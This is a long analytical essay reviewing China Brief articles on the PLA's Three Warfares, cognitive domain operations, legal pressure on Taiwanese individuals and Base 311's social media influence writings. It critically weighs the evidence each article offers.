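# China Brief on the Chinese Military's Cognitive Domain Operations and Three Warfares

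## The Three Warfares and China Brief's 2016 account of them

China Brief is a fortnightly journal of analysis on China published by the Jamestown Foundation, a private research organisation in Washington. Since 2016, several of its articles have used Chinese-language military writings to explain how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) thinks about influencing what opponents perceive and decide. The first, Elsa Kania's *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares*, appeared in the issue of August 22, 2016. The Three Warfares are public opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare, which the PLA has treated as a group since 2003.

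The Jamestown Foundation's *Submission Guide* tells authors to base every article on Chinese-language sources and to leave out policy recommendations. It gives the foundation's purpose as helping the United States and its partners understand "our adversaries in their own words". Contributors therefore read a good deal of Chinese military writing that few outsiders see, and they treat it as an adversary's.

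The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party rather than of the Chinese state. In *Winning Without Fighting*, the American analyst Dean Cheng (2013) argued that the PLA therefore has a duty to help keep the Party in power, and has tools for doing so that many other armies lack. Much of this effort is called "political work", which covers the Party's control of the troops, their ideological education and, in wartime, attempts to break the enemy's morale. In a routine example from August 2006, reported by China Brief's *In a Fortnight*, the General Political Department, then the PLA's headquarters for political work, told the entire force to study the selected works of the former Party leader Jiang Zemin. The Three Warfares belong to the wartime side of political work.

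PLA writers also divide modern warfare into stages by its leading technology. "Informationized" warfare relies on networks and data, and favors the side that gathers and uses information better. They expect it to be followed by "intelligentized" warfare, in which artificial intelligence shapes how forces fight. Kania's sources come from the informationized stage, before China Brief took up the later concept of cognitive domain operations.

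### Definitions and regulations

The 2015 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA National Defense University textbook for senior officers, briefly defines all three warfares, and Kania summarises the definitions. Public opinion warfare uses the media to weaken the adversary's will to fight and to keep one's own soldiers and civilians united. Psychological warfare attacks the adversary's resolve, decision-making and combat power, and widens its internal disputes to split it into factions. Legal warfare uses domestic law, international law and the laws of war to claim the stronger legal case and to make the adversary's conduct look illegitimate.

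Legal warfare is the least familiar of these. In 2004 the PLA's official press published a training text on it, a 619-page collection of a hundred cases, and a US Air Force research institute released an English translation in May 2026. As The Washington Times (2026) reported, one case is the 1958 shelling of Kinmen, an island that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast. During the shelling, the Chinese government declared a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and demanded that American ships ask permission before entering it. In the Chinese government's view, any American ship that came close without permission was then trespassing. According to the collection, the aim of legal warfare is to help the army win rather than to win in court, and the legal work should start before the fighting does.

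The PLA wrote the three terms into its Political Work Regulations in December 2003 and revised the regulations in 2010. Peter Mattis (2018), in *China's 'Three Warfares' in Perspective*, traces the surrounding passage, which orders the PLA to break up the enemy's forces and stop the enemy from inciting discord, back to at least 1963. In 2005 the Central Military Commission, the Party's highest military body, approved separate guidelines for the Three Warfares, and the PLA's four general departments issued them jointly. This brought the concepts into officer education, training and preparation for war.

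The PLA has never published those guidelines. Kania and the Global Taiwan Institute's *The Implications of the Three Warfares for Taiwan (Part 1)* both cite the first page of the same 2014 PLA textbook for them, so the two accounts do not corroborate each other. Kania also places the General Political Department inside the General Staff Department at one point, though her own list of the four issuing departments shows that the two were equals. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, the PLA set up trial psychological warfare forces in each military region from 1999, and more so after 2003, along with a specialism in its academies. One account still described those forces as "exploratory" in 2010, so teaching seems to have developed faster than the units that were supposed to apply it.

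### Kania's three texts

The oldest of the three books Kania discusses is the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* from the Academy of Military Science, which is a different book from the National Defense University textbook of the same title. Kania takes from it the term *huayuquan*, which in everyday Chinese can mean a right to speak. She argues that *quan* here means power rather than a right, and she follows earlier analysts in translating the term as "discursive power," the ability to control the narrative in a given situation. The Academy's strategists hold that a force contests this power by using all three warfares together. They also tie the warfares to deception, because propaganda can support a feint by drawing attention away from an operation that commanders need to hide. The book is more useful as evidence of the three warfares' standing than as a guide to their content, since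 it does not define them or describe their use in any detail.

The content comes mostly from the 2014 textbook, *An Introduction to Public Opinion Warfare, Psychological Warfare, and Legal Warfare*, by Wu Jieming and Liu Zhifu of the National Defense University. They name seven functions:

- control of public opinion
- blunting an adversary's determination
- transformation of emotion
- psychological guidance
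- collapse of an adversary's organisation
- psychological defence
- restriction through law

Five of the seven are psychological, which suggests that opinion and law serve largely as ways to influence the opponent's state of mind. Wu and Liu's basic principles are that officers should fit the three warfares into the country's wider political and diplomatic struggle, organise them around military operations, and seize the "decisive opportunity" early. Officers should also attack and defend at the same time, with the emphasis on attack, and integrate peace and war. The last principle matters most, because an army can move first in a crisis only if it has prepared its audiences, legal arguments and channels in peacetime. Wu and Liu also extend the method beyond ordinary war, to counterterrorism, peacekeeping, the protection of shipping and the closing of borders.

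The 2015 *Science of Military Strategy* is the most practical of the three. It assigns each warfare to the strategic level (the war as a whole), the campaign level (a set of linked operations) or the tactical level (single engagements).

| Warfare | Main level | Rules for carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Strategic | Demoralise the opponent with an early show of strength; create momentum to control the situation; attack key points; avoid harm to one's own side |
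| Psychological | Campaign and tactical | Combine with armed attack; attack and defend together, with attack first; use many kinds of forces, including reserves and civilians |
| Legal | Strategic | Treat national interests as the highest standard; respect the basic principles of law; centre the work on military operations; use legal rules flexibly |

The rules for public opinion warfare emphasize speed because the side that releases information first in a crisis sets the terms on which others discuss it. The rules for legal warfare conflict with each other. An officer who treats the national interest as the highest standard will respect the principles of law only as far as that interest allows, and the call for flexibility also makes it easier to set those principles aside.

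Kania concludes that the PLA was building the Three Warfares into its general strategic thinking and tying them more closely to conventional operations. The Global Taiwan Institute's *The Implications of the Three Warfares for Taiwan (Part 2)* describes a fourth book that supports her second point, a 2012 Academy of Military Science textbook on joint campaigns. The textbook assigns the warfares to specific phases of an attack. Public opinion and psychological warfare help create momentum before the war. Once an offensive is under way, the commander uses all three warfares alongside firepower to make the enemy's morale collapse.

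### The South China Sea ruling

In July 2016, a few weeks before Kania wrote, an international tribunal ruled largely in favour of the Philippines in its dispute with China over the South China Sea. The Chinese government rejected the ruling. Kania opens with this case and interprets the government's response as a combined use of the three warfares.

Official media waged public opinion warfare by dismissing the arbitration as a "farce" and blaming the United States for militarising the region. China's ambassador in Washington, Cui Tiankai, made the legal argument that the case would undermine the authority of international law, and that China was defending the law by rejecting it. To apply psychological pressure, China began regular "combat readiness patrols" over the sea with H-6K bombers. According to a chronology from the maritime security group CIMSEC, a Chinese vice foreign minister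 asserted a right to declare an air defence zone on July 13, and just two days later China posted pictures of the bombers over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both China and the Philippines claim. These efforts reinforced one another. The legal argument gave the media a line to repeat, the bombers made China's claim look risky to challenge, and the pictures conveyed the threat to people who would never see the aircraft.

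Kania documents both the books and the behaviour with care, but the link between them is weak because she has no order or plan that connects them and relies on resemblance. A government unfamiliar with the Three Warfares might also have disputed the ruling, blamed a rival and sent aircraft. Kania also counts attacks that flooded Philippine government websites with traffic as part of the response, and describes the attempts to punish the Philippines as deniable. She cites a news report for these attacks and offers no evidence of who ordered them. Her judgement that China had already shown its efforts to be effective goes further than the article's evidence supports, since she does not measure a change in any audience's views.

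Kania is more careful about the books themselves, but only in her third endnote. She introduces them in the main text as authoritative, then explains in the note that such works are primarily theoretical, that they reflect the views of the institutions that produced them rather than of the PLA as a whole, and that readers should not take them as official statements of strategy or doctrine. She adds that the 2013 book may carry more authority than the 2015 one, because the Academy of Military Science has a more direct part in making strategy. Given this caveat, the article can establish only what the PLA taught its senior officers about the Three Warfares in the mid-2010s.

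### How much weight the concept deserves

Mattis, who edited China Brief earlier in the decade and now directs it as Jamestown's president, raised a different objection in his 2018 essay. He argues that Western analysts had begun to use the Three Warfares as a stand-in for all Chinese influence operations, which gets the hierarchy backwards because the PLA follows the Party. He therefore recommends that anyone who wants to understand how China shapes foreign opinion begin with Party reports, plans, laws and leaders' speeches. He does not dispute what the military texts contain.

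His evidence mostly concerns which institutions carry out the work. The military did not lead the founding in 2012 of Sansha, a city that administers China's claims in the South China Sea, though defence analysts liked to cite it. When Chinese vessels intercepted the American survey ship *Bowditch*, the foreign ministry and the Propaganda Department supplied the legal rationale and the public rebuttals. The Party's foremost united front body, which brings outside elites into its orbit, had more than 630,000 members. In his view, the PLA adds a large publishing operation, some officers skilled at belligerent language, a network of think tanks and exchange bodies, and above all weapons that make foreign governments cautious. He cites the DF-21D anti-ship missile, whose deployment forced American planners to adjust even though, as far as the public record showed, the PLA had never tested it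 against a moving target like an aircraft carrier.

Mattis also explains why the concept appeared when it did. In the early 2000s the PLA was raising its training standards and cutting the hours for political education, and political commissars needed a role in warfighting. Chinese officers had studied the 1991 Gulf War and admired the diplomatic campaign that isolated Iraq and the leaflets and broadcasts that persuaded its troops to surrender. The Three Warfares let the commissars claim this kind of work as their own. If he is right, the textbooks are partly the commissars' argument for their own usefulness, which is another reason to keep Kania's endnote in mind.

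The South China Sea example supports Mattis's argument. Of the actions that Kania lists, only the bomber patrols were clearly the PLA's, and diplomats and civilian media did much of the rest. However, Mattis's comparison counts journalists and committee members and does not measure how well they persuade people. The habit he criticised continued after his essay. In its 2023 report on the Chinese military, the US Department of Defense treated China's maritime claims and its blurring of different "One China" positions as examples of the PLA's Three Warfares, as the Lieber Institute noted in *Multi-Domain Legal Warfare*.

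Three years before Kania, China Brief published a closer look at one PLA contribution, the officers who call for war on television. Andrew Chubb, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Western Australia, examined them in a two-part study. He discusses them as part of the PLA's external propaganda work and doesn't use the label "Three Warfares", but the subject is the same. In part one, in China Brief (2013), he goes through the careers of Luo Yuan, Dai Xu and Zhang Zhaozhong and finds that they came from academia, intelligence and propaganda, and that none had held a senior command. Zhang said that he needed clearance from three separate offices to speak to foreign media. Chubb concludes that the officers' threats are authorised propaganda, and that foreign reporters are wrong to treat them as signs of a policy struggle. Some Chinese insiders disagreed. The foreign policy scholar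 Wang Jisi complained in 2012 of "reckless statements, made with no official authorization".

Part two, *Propaganda as Policy?*, follows the officers through the 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal. Luo appeared in the media almost daily and urged the government to send in troops. The *Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, publicised a survey in which nearly 80 per cent of Chinese respondents supported military retaliation against "provocation". China's foreign ministry then posted a military newspaper's warning that the dispute had become a matter of "national dignity and even social stability". Chinese diplomats were telling their Philippine counterparts the same thing. The apparent message was that the Chinese public would not let its government back down. The Philippine ships eventually left and China kept control of the shoal.

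Chubb does not claim that the talk of war caused the withdrawal. China applied economic and diplomatic pressure at the same time, and the Philippine president publicly dismissed Luo's threat as lacking substance. Chubb still shows the mechanism at work in more detail than Kania does, tracing the officers' statements to their audience in Manila.

### Legal measures against individuals in Taiwan

By 2025 China Brief was also reporting on legal pressure against individuals. On June 5 a district police branch in Guangzhou offered 10,000 renminbi (about $1,400) for information leading to the capture of 20 people from the Taiwanese military's information and electronic warfare command. The police accused them of a cyberattack on a Chinese technology company. In the July 2025 issue of China Brief, Sze Fung Lee called it the first known case in which Chinese police had targeted Taiwanese military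 personnel through law enforcement.

In *Taiwan Bounty*, Lee reconstructs the day from time stamps. Within two minutes, the state news agency Xinhua repeated the notice, with photographs and personal details. It also cited a 43-page technical report released the same day by a state computer virus centre and the security company 360. Within three hours all the main state outlets had run near-identical stories, and by mid-afternoon the Taiwan Affairs Office, the government body for relations with the island, had joined in. The district police, who were supposedly handling the case, posted about it only three times, and the city's police headquarters posted nothing about it on its own accounts. This is good circumstantial evidence of planning above the local level.

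Lee's further claim that the accusation "appears to be fabricated" is less well supported. It rests on how little the police disclosed about the attack and its victim, and Lee does not test the technical report's findings. Taiwan's defence minister did criticise the list of names, saying that its compilers had used outdated public information, including old Facebook profiles, and that two-thirds of the people on it had already retired.

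On October 28 the police in Chongqing opened a criminal investigation into Puma Shen, a member of Taiwan's legislature and a co-founder of Kuma Academy, which trains civilians in civil defence. Arran Hope, the journal's editor, reported in China Brief (2025) that Shen was the first sitting Taiwanese lawmaker to face such an investigation. (Shen has written for China Brief, as both Lee and Hope disclose.) The police relied on China's criminal law and on guidelines from June 2024, in which China's highest court, its top prosecutors and three ministries set out how to punish "diehard" supporters of Taiwan independence.

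Chinese police cannot make arrests in Taiwan. Khaosod English (2025) described a further wanted notice that October as largely symbolic, and Hope concedes that the investigation may do little to stop Shen. The measures can still have a psychological effect, because they attach a lasting and uncertain risk to a public role. Someone on a wanted list has to wonder which third countries are safe to visit. Taiwan's government feared that China would next seek Shen's arrest through Interpol, the international police organisation, and Hope points out that China has used Interpol notices against critics before. China can also target relatives. In June the Taiwan Affairs Office had announced sanctions on a company that belongs to Shen's father. Publishing photographs and identity numbers invites strangers to harass the people on the list. The more important audience may be people who have not been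 named, such as a young officer choosing a posting or an academic deciding whether to speak, who can avoid all of this by staying quiet.

These cases match the textbook definition of legal warfare in their method, since they use domestic law to brand an opponent as a criminal. They match it less well in that the police and the Taiwan Affairs Office acted, not the PLA, and there was no military operation for the law to support. In *Chinese Lawfare in Conflict*, Crispin Smith (2025) distinguishes the legal pressure China already applies in peacetime from "operational lawfare", the use of such pressure during an armed conflict, and the 2025 measures belong to the peacetime category.

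Lee acknowledges that psychological effects are difficult to assess, but judges that the Guangzhou notice met at least some of its aims because it received wide coverage in Taiwan and brought the government under more scrutiny. The coverage shows that the threat reached its audience. Showing that it deterred anyone would require cases of officers who resigned or critics who fell silent, and neither Lee nor Hope offers one.

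## The 2019 article on cognitive domain operations

Three years after Kania's article, China Brief published *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019) by Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He argued that PLA researchers were expanding psychological warfare into a broader concept, cognitive domain operations (CDO), which he defined as the use of information to influence how an adversary thinks, from public opinion in peacetime to commanders' decisions in war.

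Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats CDO as part of psychological warfare, which the PLA counts as part of information operations. He judged that the PLA was "very likely in the early stages" of developing the capability, because its writers used several names for it and complained about their own shortcomings. His subtitle, "The PLA's New Holistic Concept for Influence Operations", suggests a more settled idea.

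### Mind superiority and Zeng Huafeng's tactics

The goal of CDO is *zhinaoquan*, or "mind superiority", which would let one side shape or even control what the enemy thinks and decides. The concept extends existing PLA theory, which held that a force needs superiority at sea, in the air and in information. The analogy is loose, since a commander can't check who controls an opponent's beliefs the way one can see whose aircraft control the sky.

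The leading theorist is Zeng Huafeng of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. In a 2017 article in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, he and a co-author describe "cognitive space" as the area where feelings, perceptions, beliefs and values exist and where people make decisions through reasoning. They include morale, leadership, training and public opinion in it. They propose using information and popular culture as weapons against anyone from a single person to the world's population. Zeng considers this the ultimate form of winning without fighting.

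He lists four tactics. Suppose that a government wants to weaken a smaller neighbour's will to resist:

- Perception manipulation works through propaganda narratives. The government might keep repeating that the neighbour's allies will abandon it in a war.
- Cutting off historical memory makes people more open to new values. The government might promote films in which the neighbour's war of independence looks pointless.
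- Changing the paradigm of thinking means converting elites to another ideology. The government might pay for courses at which the neighbour's future officials learn to admire its political system.
- Deconstructing symbols weakens national identity. The government might spread jokes that make the neighbour's flag or anthem embarrassing.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga introduces these tactics right after the 2017 article, but his endnote cites a June 2014 interview with Zeng. Beauchamp-Mustafaga himself says that PLA writers at that time were mainly worried about foreign subversion of China. Zeng also drew on American psychological operations against the Soviet Union. The four tactics may therefore describe what Zeng thought the United States did to its enemies as much as what he wanted the PLA to do.

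### Three phases of PLA research

The term "cognitive domain" is American. In 2001 the US Department of Defense sent Congress a report on network-centric warfare, the idea that forces gain an advantage by sharing information quickly over a network. The report added a cognitive domain (the minds of the people involved) to the physical domain (troops and weapons) and the information domain (data). In 2006 an American joint publication on information operations described how to target the cognitive domain, using psychological operations to influence adversaries and deception to mislead them.

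PLA writers had taken up the idea by 2005, when Beauchamp-Mustafaga's first phase begins. They studied how commanders think and decide in wartime, and did not yet regard the internet as the most important channel. Many seem to have relied on a single book, a 2005 study of American operations theory published by the Academy of Military Science's press.

In an endnote, Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes a PLA article that gets a 2016 US Army manual partly wrong. The article correctly says that the manual introduced "multi-domain battle", a concept for combining land, sea, air, space and cyber forces, but wrongly says that the manual focuses on winning the advantage in the cognitive domain. He suspects that its writers relied on other PLA sources instead of the manual. His main text is less careful than the note, since it says that American multi-domain operations "explicitly seek" this advantage.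 For the newer American strategy, he cites a December 2018 Army pamphlet without quoting it. If PLA authors learn about American doctrine from one another, a mistake can spread and become an argument for a Chinese programme to match the supposed American one.

The second phase, from 2013 to 2016, was defensive. The PLA had noticed the dangers of social media during the Iranian protests of 2009, and the Arab Spring strengthened the Party's belief that the United States was using social media to bring down governments. Zeng and his colleague Shi Haiming set out a concept of "national cognitive security" in 2013 and published the book *Mind Superiority* in 2014. The 2015 National Defense University textbook, from which Kania took her definitions, warned that unnamed countries had used Twitter and Facebook to start "color revolutions" (popular uprisings against governments).

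Beauchamp-Mustafaga credits Zeng and Shi with being the first in the PLA to tell a wide audience that the internet could shift a whole nation's opinion. However, another endnote mentions a 2012 book by Lu Jixuan that already has "cognitive domain operations" in its subtitle. Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not obtain the book. PLA authors cite it less often than Zeng and Shi's book, but its existence makes it unclear when the concept took shape and whether it was defensive at first.

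In the third phase, PLA writers extended CDO to offensive use against entire societies in peacetime. As evidence, Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites a December 2016 article in *China Military Science*, a May 2019 article in *National Defense*, and the spread of the term across PLA institutions, including a Rocket Force university and an electronic equipment test centre. He does not quote what these sources propose. His firmer evidence is a 2018 article on equipment by engineers at Base 311, the PLA's main psychological warfare unit, and the interference that Taiwan's government reported in its elections that year.

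The phases also overlap. In 2013, during the supposedly defensive phase, a teaching guide for officers from the Academy of Military Science explained how to plant false information in an enemy's information systems in peacetime and in war. Offensive deception therefore predates 2016. The later writers added a much larger target, the enemy's whole population, and social media as a way to reach it.

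### Lessons from other countries' wars

In *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain*, Jackson Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023) find that a related term, "social media warfare," also began defensively. PLA writers use it for nonphysical military activity that opposing sides carry out on social media. The earliest use the researchers found is in a September 2015 *PLA Daily* article about Iran's 2009 protests and the Arab Spring. They think these examples especially worried China because it had faced unrest in Tibet in 2008 and Xinjiang in 2009. They say the term is not doctrine.

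PLA writers then looked to foreign wars for lessons. Their earliest example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which predates social media. Writing in *PLA Daily* in 2020, Zhang Hui argued that the US government had used the media to spread the claims that Saddam Hussein was working with Osama bin Laden and had weapons of mass destruction. This won bipartisan support and freed the government from many political constraints at home. Zhang concluded that armed forces should build the ability to influence opinion alongside their conventional strength. Earlier PLA authors had cited the same war as an example of public opinion warfare, so Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggest that some of the new writing recycles old ideas.

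According to a 2023 article in *Military Correspondent*, the Israeli military had a division collecting material before the 2014 war in Gaza began, such as biographies of Hamas leaders and cases in which Israel had tried to avoid harming civilians. During the war, the Israeli military posted a photograph of a bloodied Hamas commander, while Hamas mocked Israel's missile defences as a "paper tiger". The PLA author wanted the Chinese military to develop its own professional social media unit. *Military Correspondent* is a journal for military journalists, who would have an obvious place in such a unit. Mattis made a similar point about the political commissars and the Three Warfares.

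In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, both Armenia and Azerbaijan used official accounts to falsely claim that they had destroyed targets, hoping to confuse enemy commanders. Azerbaijan also posted pictures of wrecked equipment and captured supply lines to encourage its own soldiers and demoralise Armenia's. The *PLA Daily* article concluded that social media's influence had "surpassed even the actual war". That is hard to accept, since Azerbaijan retook territory by force and its pictures were persuasive largely because its army was winning.

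### The six technologies

Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites a 2018 article on the tools of CDO by six researchers at the National University of Defense Technology. The researchers divide the technologies into those that work above the threshold of awareness, which affect a person's ability to think and function, and subliminal ones, which are supposed to affect emotions, willpower and beliefs without the person noticing.

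| Group | Technology | Purpose | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Cognitive survey | Measure an adversary's perceptions, motives, emotions and needs | Established for questionnaires and laboratory brain imaging; speculative for a hostile leader at a distance |
| Above the threshold | Cognitive interference | Disturb thinking with light, electromagnetic waves or microwaves | Established for dazzling lasers; doubtful for steering decisions |
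| Above the threshold | Cognitive strengthening | Improve one's own side's thinking | Established for training and stimulants; speculative for larger gains |
| Subliminal | Information processing | Collect and prepare content | Established as data work; its value depends on whether subliminal messages work |
| Subliminal | Information implantation | Hide messages in content and create "synthetic information" | Established for synthetic media; doubtful for hidden messages that change beliefs |
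| Subliminal | Information detection | Probably to find an adversary's hidden messages | Feasible, but useful only if the threat is real |

The boldest claims are about interference. The researchers write that waves can cause confusion and even hallucinations, and eventually lead the enemy to act against its own interests. They include infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear, among weapons that could cause "confusion and madness". A beam that hurts or disorients someone can stop them from doing their job, but the researchers do not explain how a wave would make that person take a particular decision.

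Subliminal messaging has a similar weakness. Psychologists can produce small, brief effects in the laboratory by showing people images too quickly for them to notice, but there is no good evidence that this can change political loyalties. PLA researchers have nonetheless pursued the idea for years, at first for use on their own soldiers. In 2013 a group of them wrote about using it to instil the "core values" of revolutionary soldiers, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga reports that instructors tried some of these methods on students in a class on the Three Warfares. He also notes that Zeng and Shi's book, the 2018 framework and the Base 311 article all mention subliminal messaging, and takes this as a sign that CDO was absorbing older lines of research. The overlap shows a lasting interest, but he has no evidence that the PLA merged the programmes or their budgets.

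Beauchamp-Mustafaga later became more sceptical of the hardware. His RAND report, *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (2023), groups sonic weapons, lasers, subliminal messaging and holograms as "legacy proposals", old ideas that still attract interest. He could not tell whether the most ambitious researchers represented mainstream PLA thinking or were outliers competing for money. He concluded that most of the technologies would be unlikely to change China's strategic behaviour much even if they worked.

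His main worry was overconfidence. If Chinese leaders believed they could predict an American president's decisions, they might take risks in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid. They might then react unpredictably when the president did something they hadn't predicted. The technology could therefore be dangerous even if it didn't work, as long as leaders trusted it.

### Were any of these weapons in use?

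In the 2019 article, Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote that there were signs China was "already deploying at least some of these weapons". He cited laser incidents and a set of unexplained illnesses, and the evidence for the two is very different.

The lasers are the stronger case because the technology is real and one of the accusations is specific. In 2018 the US military directly accused China of aiming lasers at pilots near the PLA's base in Djibouti, in East Africa, and hinted at Chinese involvement in similar incidents over the East China Sea. However, a laser that dazzles a pilot affects eyesight, so it is a cognitive weapon only in the broad sense of the 2018 framework. In his 2023 report, Beauchamp-Mustafaga found strong evidence that the PLA had used lasers, but said it was unclear whether it had intended this as psychological warfare.

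The illnesses occurred at the US consulate in Guangzhou, southern China. One employee reported symptoms from late 2017 until April 2018, and a medical evaluation in the United States found a mild traumatic brain injury. According to DW's *US consulate staffer in China suffers 'abnormal' injury*, the US embassy said it could not connect the case with the illnesses that US diplomats had reported in Havana. More staff left Guangzhou in June. The Chinese government said it had investigated and found nothing that could explain the symptoms (NPR, 2018). Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledged that nobody had blamed a specific country, but he cited a press report that microwave weapons were the suspected cause.

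US intelligence agencies later examined such cases worldwide, calling them "anomalous health incidents". In their last published assessment, the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), most of the agencies involved judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. Two partly disagreed, both with low confidence. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon on a small number of the people affected. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported cases. Most laboratory studies of radio-frequency energy, which includes microwaves, had found no harmful effects, though a few recent ones had mixed results.

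In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, rescinded that assessment and a similar one from 2023. Her office said that they had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study, CNN's Katie Bo Lillis reported in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*. The agencies do not appear to have published a replacement. *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026) notes that the Pentagon renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team in July, so the Pentagon evidently takes the possibility of a weapon seriously.

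Withdrawing a judgement that an attack was very unlikely does not show that one took place, let alone that China carried it out. Many victims blame Russia. The US government also spent more than $10 million on a device that some officials thought might resemble the weapon, and Lillis reports that the device contained Russian components. The Guangzhou illnesses therefore do not support the claim that the PLA was using cognitive weapons, and the lasers support it only weakly.

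The patents are even weaker evidence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga writes that the PLA had been patenting technologies related to the cognitive domain since at least 2018, and treats this as further proof that it was putting CDO into practice. His endnote lists three patents, whose titles describe a method of calculation for safety management in complex space systems, a way to simulate combat effectiveness, and a procedure for assessing "cognitive domain" understanding of equipment. None of the titles mentions propaganda, social media or a foreign audience, and only the last contains the words "cognitive domain". The full texts might be more relevant, but he doesn't quote them. The patent numbers also end in the letter A, which marks published applications that the Chinese patent office may or may not have granted.

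### From psychological warfare to an update of the Three Warfares

By 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga no longer treated CDO as a branch of psychological warfare. In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), his February testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, he said that CDO appeared to be a technological update of the Three Warfares as a whole. The PLA had developed the Three Warfares for the informationized stage of war, and CDO would adapt them to the intelligentized stage.

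CDO now had four aspects:

- "reading the brain", or understanding how others think
- "controlling the brain", or influencing and perhaps directing an adversary's thoughts and behaviour
- "resembling the brain", or using the human brain as a model for better computers
- "strengthening the brain", or improving one's own thinking and performance

Most of the 2018 technologies fit this scheme. Cognitive survey is a way of reading the brain, while interference and subliminal messages are attempts to control it. Computer design has no counterpart among the six. In 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga mentioned it only in an endnote on translation, which explained that *zhinaoquan* can also mean "brain control", a term the PLA used for linking brains with machines and for modelling artificial intelligence on the brain. Five years later this was part of the concept itself. Because the definition is so wide,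 a PLA paper on the cognitive domain may have nothing to do with influencing anyone, so counting such papers is a poor way to measure interest in influence operations.

He also changed his explanation of the concept's origins. In 2019 he called CDO "largely inspired" by the American military's emphasis on the cognitive domain, together with the Party's fear of American subversion. In 2024 he said that PLA researchers often credit the idea to the United States, but that their interest is fundamentally about keeping the Party in power. The 2024 explanation is more consistent with the second phase of his history and with the PLA's sometimes poor reading of American manuals.

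Beauchamp-Mustafaga considers CDO the PLA's primary concept for online influence operations since the late 2010s. But he attributes the claim that the mind is the new centre of warfare to a group of researchers, many of them specialists in influence operations, and writes that it was "not yet the official PLA view". The group reasons that an enemy loses when its leaders decide to give up, so a force that can bring about this decision does not need to destroy the enemy's army first. Others in the PLA divide up warfare differently. The 2020 edition of the National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* lists the new domains as space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence.

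The PLA's official dictionary of military terms does not define "cognitive warfare", "command of cognition" or related terms. The edition he consulted dates from 2011, before these terms became popular, so their absence is weak evidence about their present status. He expects future editions to include them.

Some later writers have treated the matter as settled. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, states that the Party "now recognizes the cognitive realm as a unique domain of warfare". It supports this by quoting a description of CDO that is almost word for word the one in Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2019 article. But he was summarising how PLA researchers framed a concept he thought was at an early stage, and he reported no Party decision to adopt it.

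## Plans and operations against Taiwan and Vietnam

Most research on Chinese disinformation in Taiwan starts with suspicious posts and tries to trace who wrote them. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun (2021), in *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan*, call such posts and their apparent consequences "outputs". They want researchers to pay more attention to "inputs", meaning the writings, plans and technical preparations of the organisations likely to be responsible.

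Inputs can show what a unit's members wanted, which platforms they had studied and what equipment they lacked, but not whether a commander approved an idea or anyone carried it out. Outputs can show that an account was fake or a story false, but the person behind it might work for the PLA, another Chinese agency or a marketing firm, or might be a Taiwanese citizen who agrees with the message. The case for PLA involvement is much stronger if investigators can trace accounts to a unit whose staff had described the same technique, though that still wouldn't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

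Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun also accuse Taiwanese researchers of reading the wrong PLA sources. They point out that Puma Shen, the legislator and disinformation researcher, writes the Chinese term for CDO slightly differently from the most authoritative PLA texts, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga himself had listed Shen's version as a variant in 2019. Their better evidence is that a Taiwanese defence institute's annual report cited no PLA sources on the subject.

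### Base 311's writings

The two researchers apply their method to Base 311. The base belonged to the General Political Department until the PLA's reorganisation, begun in 2015, moved it to the new Strategic Support Force. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force* says it reportedly joined that force's Network Systems Department, alongside cyber and electronic warfare units. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025) recounts that the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force on April 19, 2024 and regrouped its parts. In *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith (2024) place Base 311 under the Network Systems Department's successor, the Cyberspace Force, and call it the PLA's only known unit for influence operations abroad.

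Staff of the Huayi Broadcasting Company wrote most of the articles. Mark Stokes, an American specialist on the PLA, has described Huayi as probably one of Base 311's regiment-level units and its commercial face. The articles are evidence about the base only if he is right. They also appeared in open journals, where officers would be unlikely to describe secret plans.

In September 2011, a Huayi online editor surveyed Taiwan's social media and recommended using it for propaganda. The editor wanted China to promote its own platforms there, start discussion topics, and invite pro-China experts to open accounts. In November 2014, staff from Huayi and Voice of the Strait, the base's main radio channel, advised propagandists to learn the style and vocabulary of young Taiwanese. They still saw Facebook and Twitter largely as support for radio.

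Events in Taiwan that year made social media seem more important. In the spring, protesters of the Sunflower Movement occupied the legislature to stop a trade agreement with China. In November, Ko Wen-je was elected mayor of Taipei after a campaign that relied heavily on social media. An August 2015 article examined his methods, including his use of data analysis to adjust his messages. It also expressed concern that social media had turned opposition to the trade agreement into opposition to China in general. The next month, another article recommended setting up pages on Taiwanese networks and building a following.

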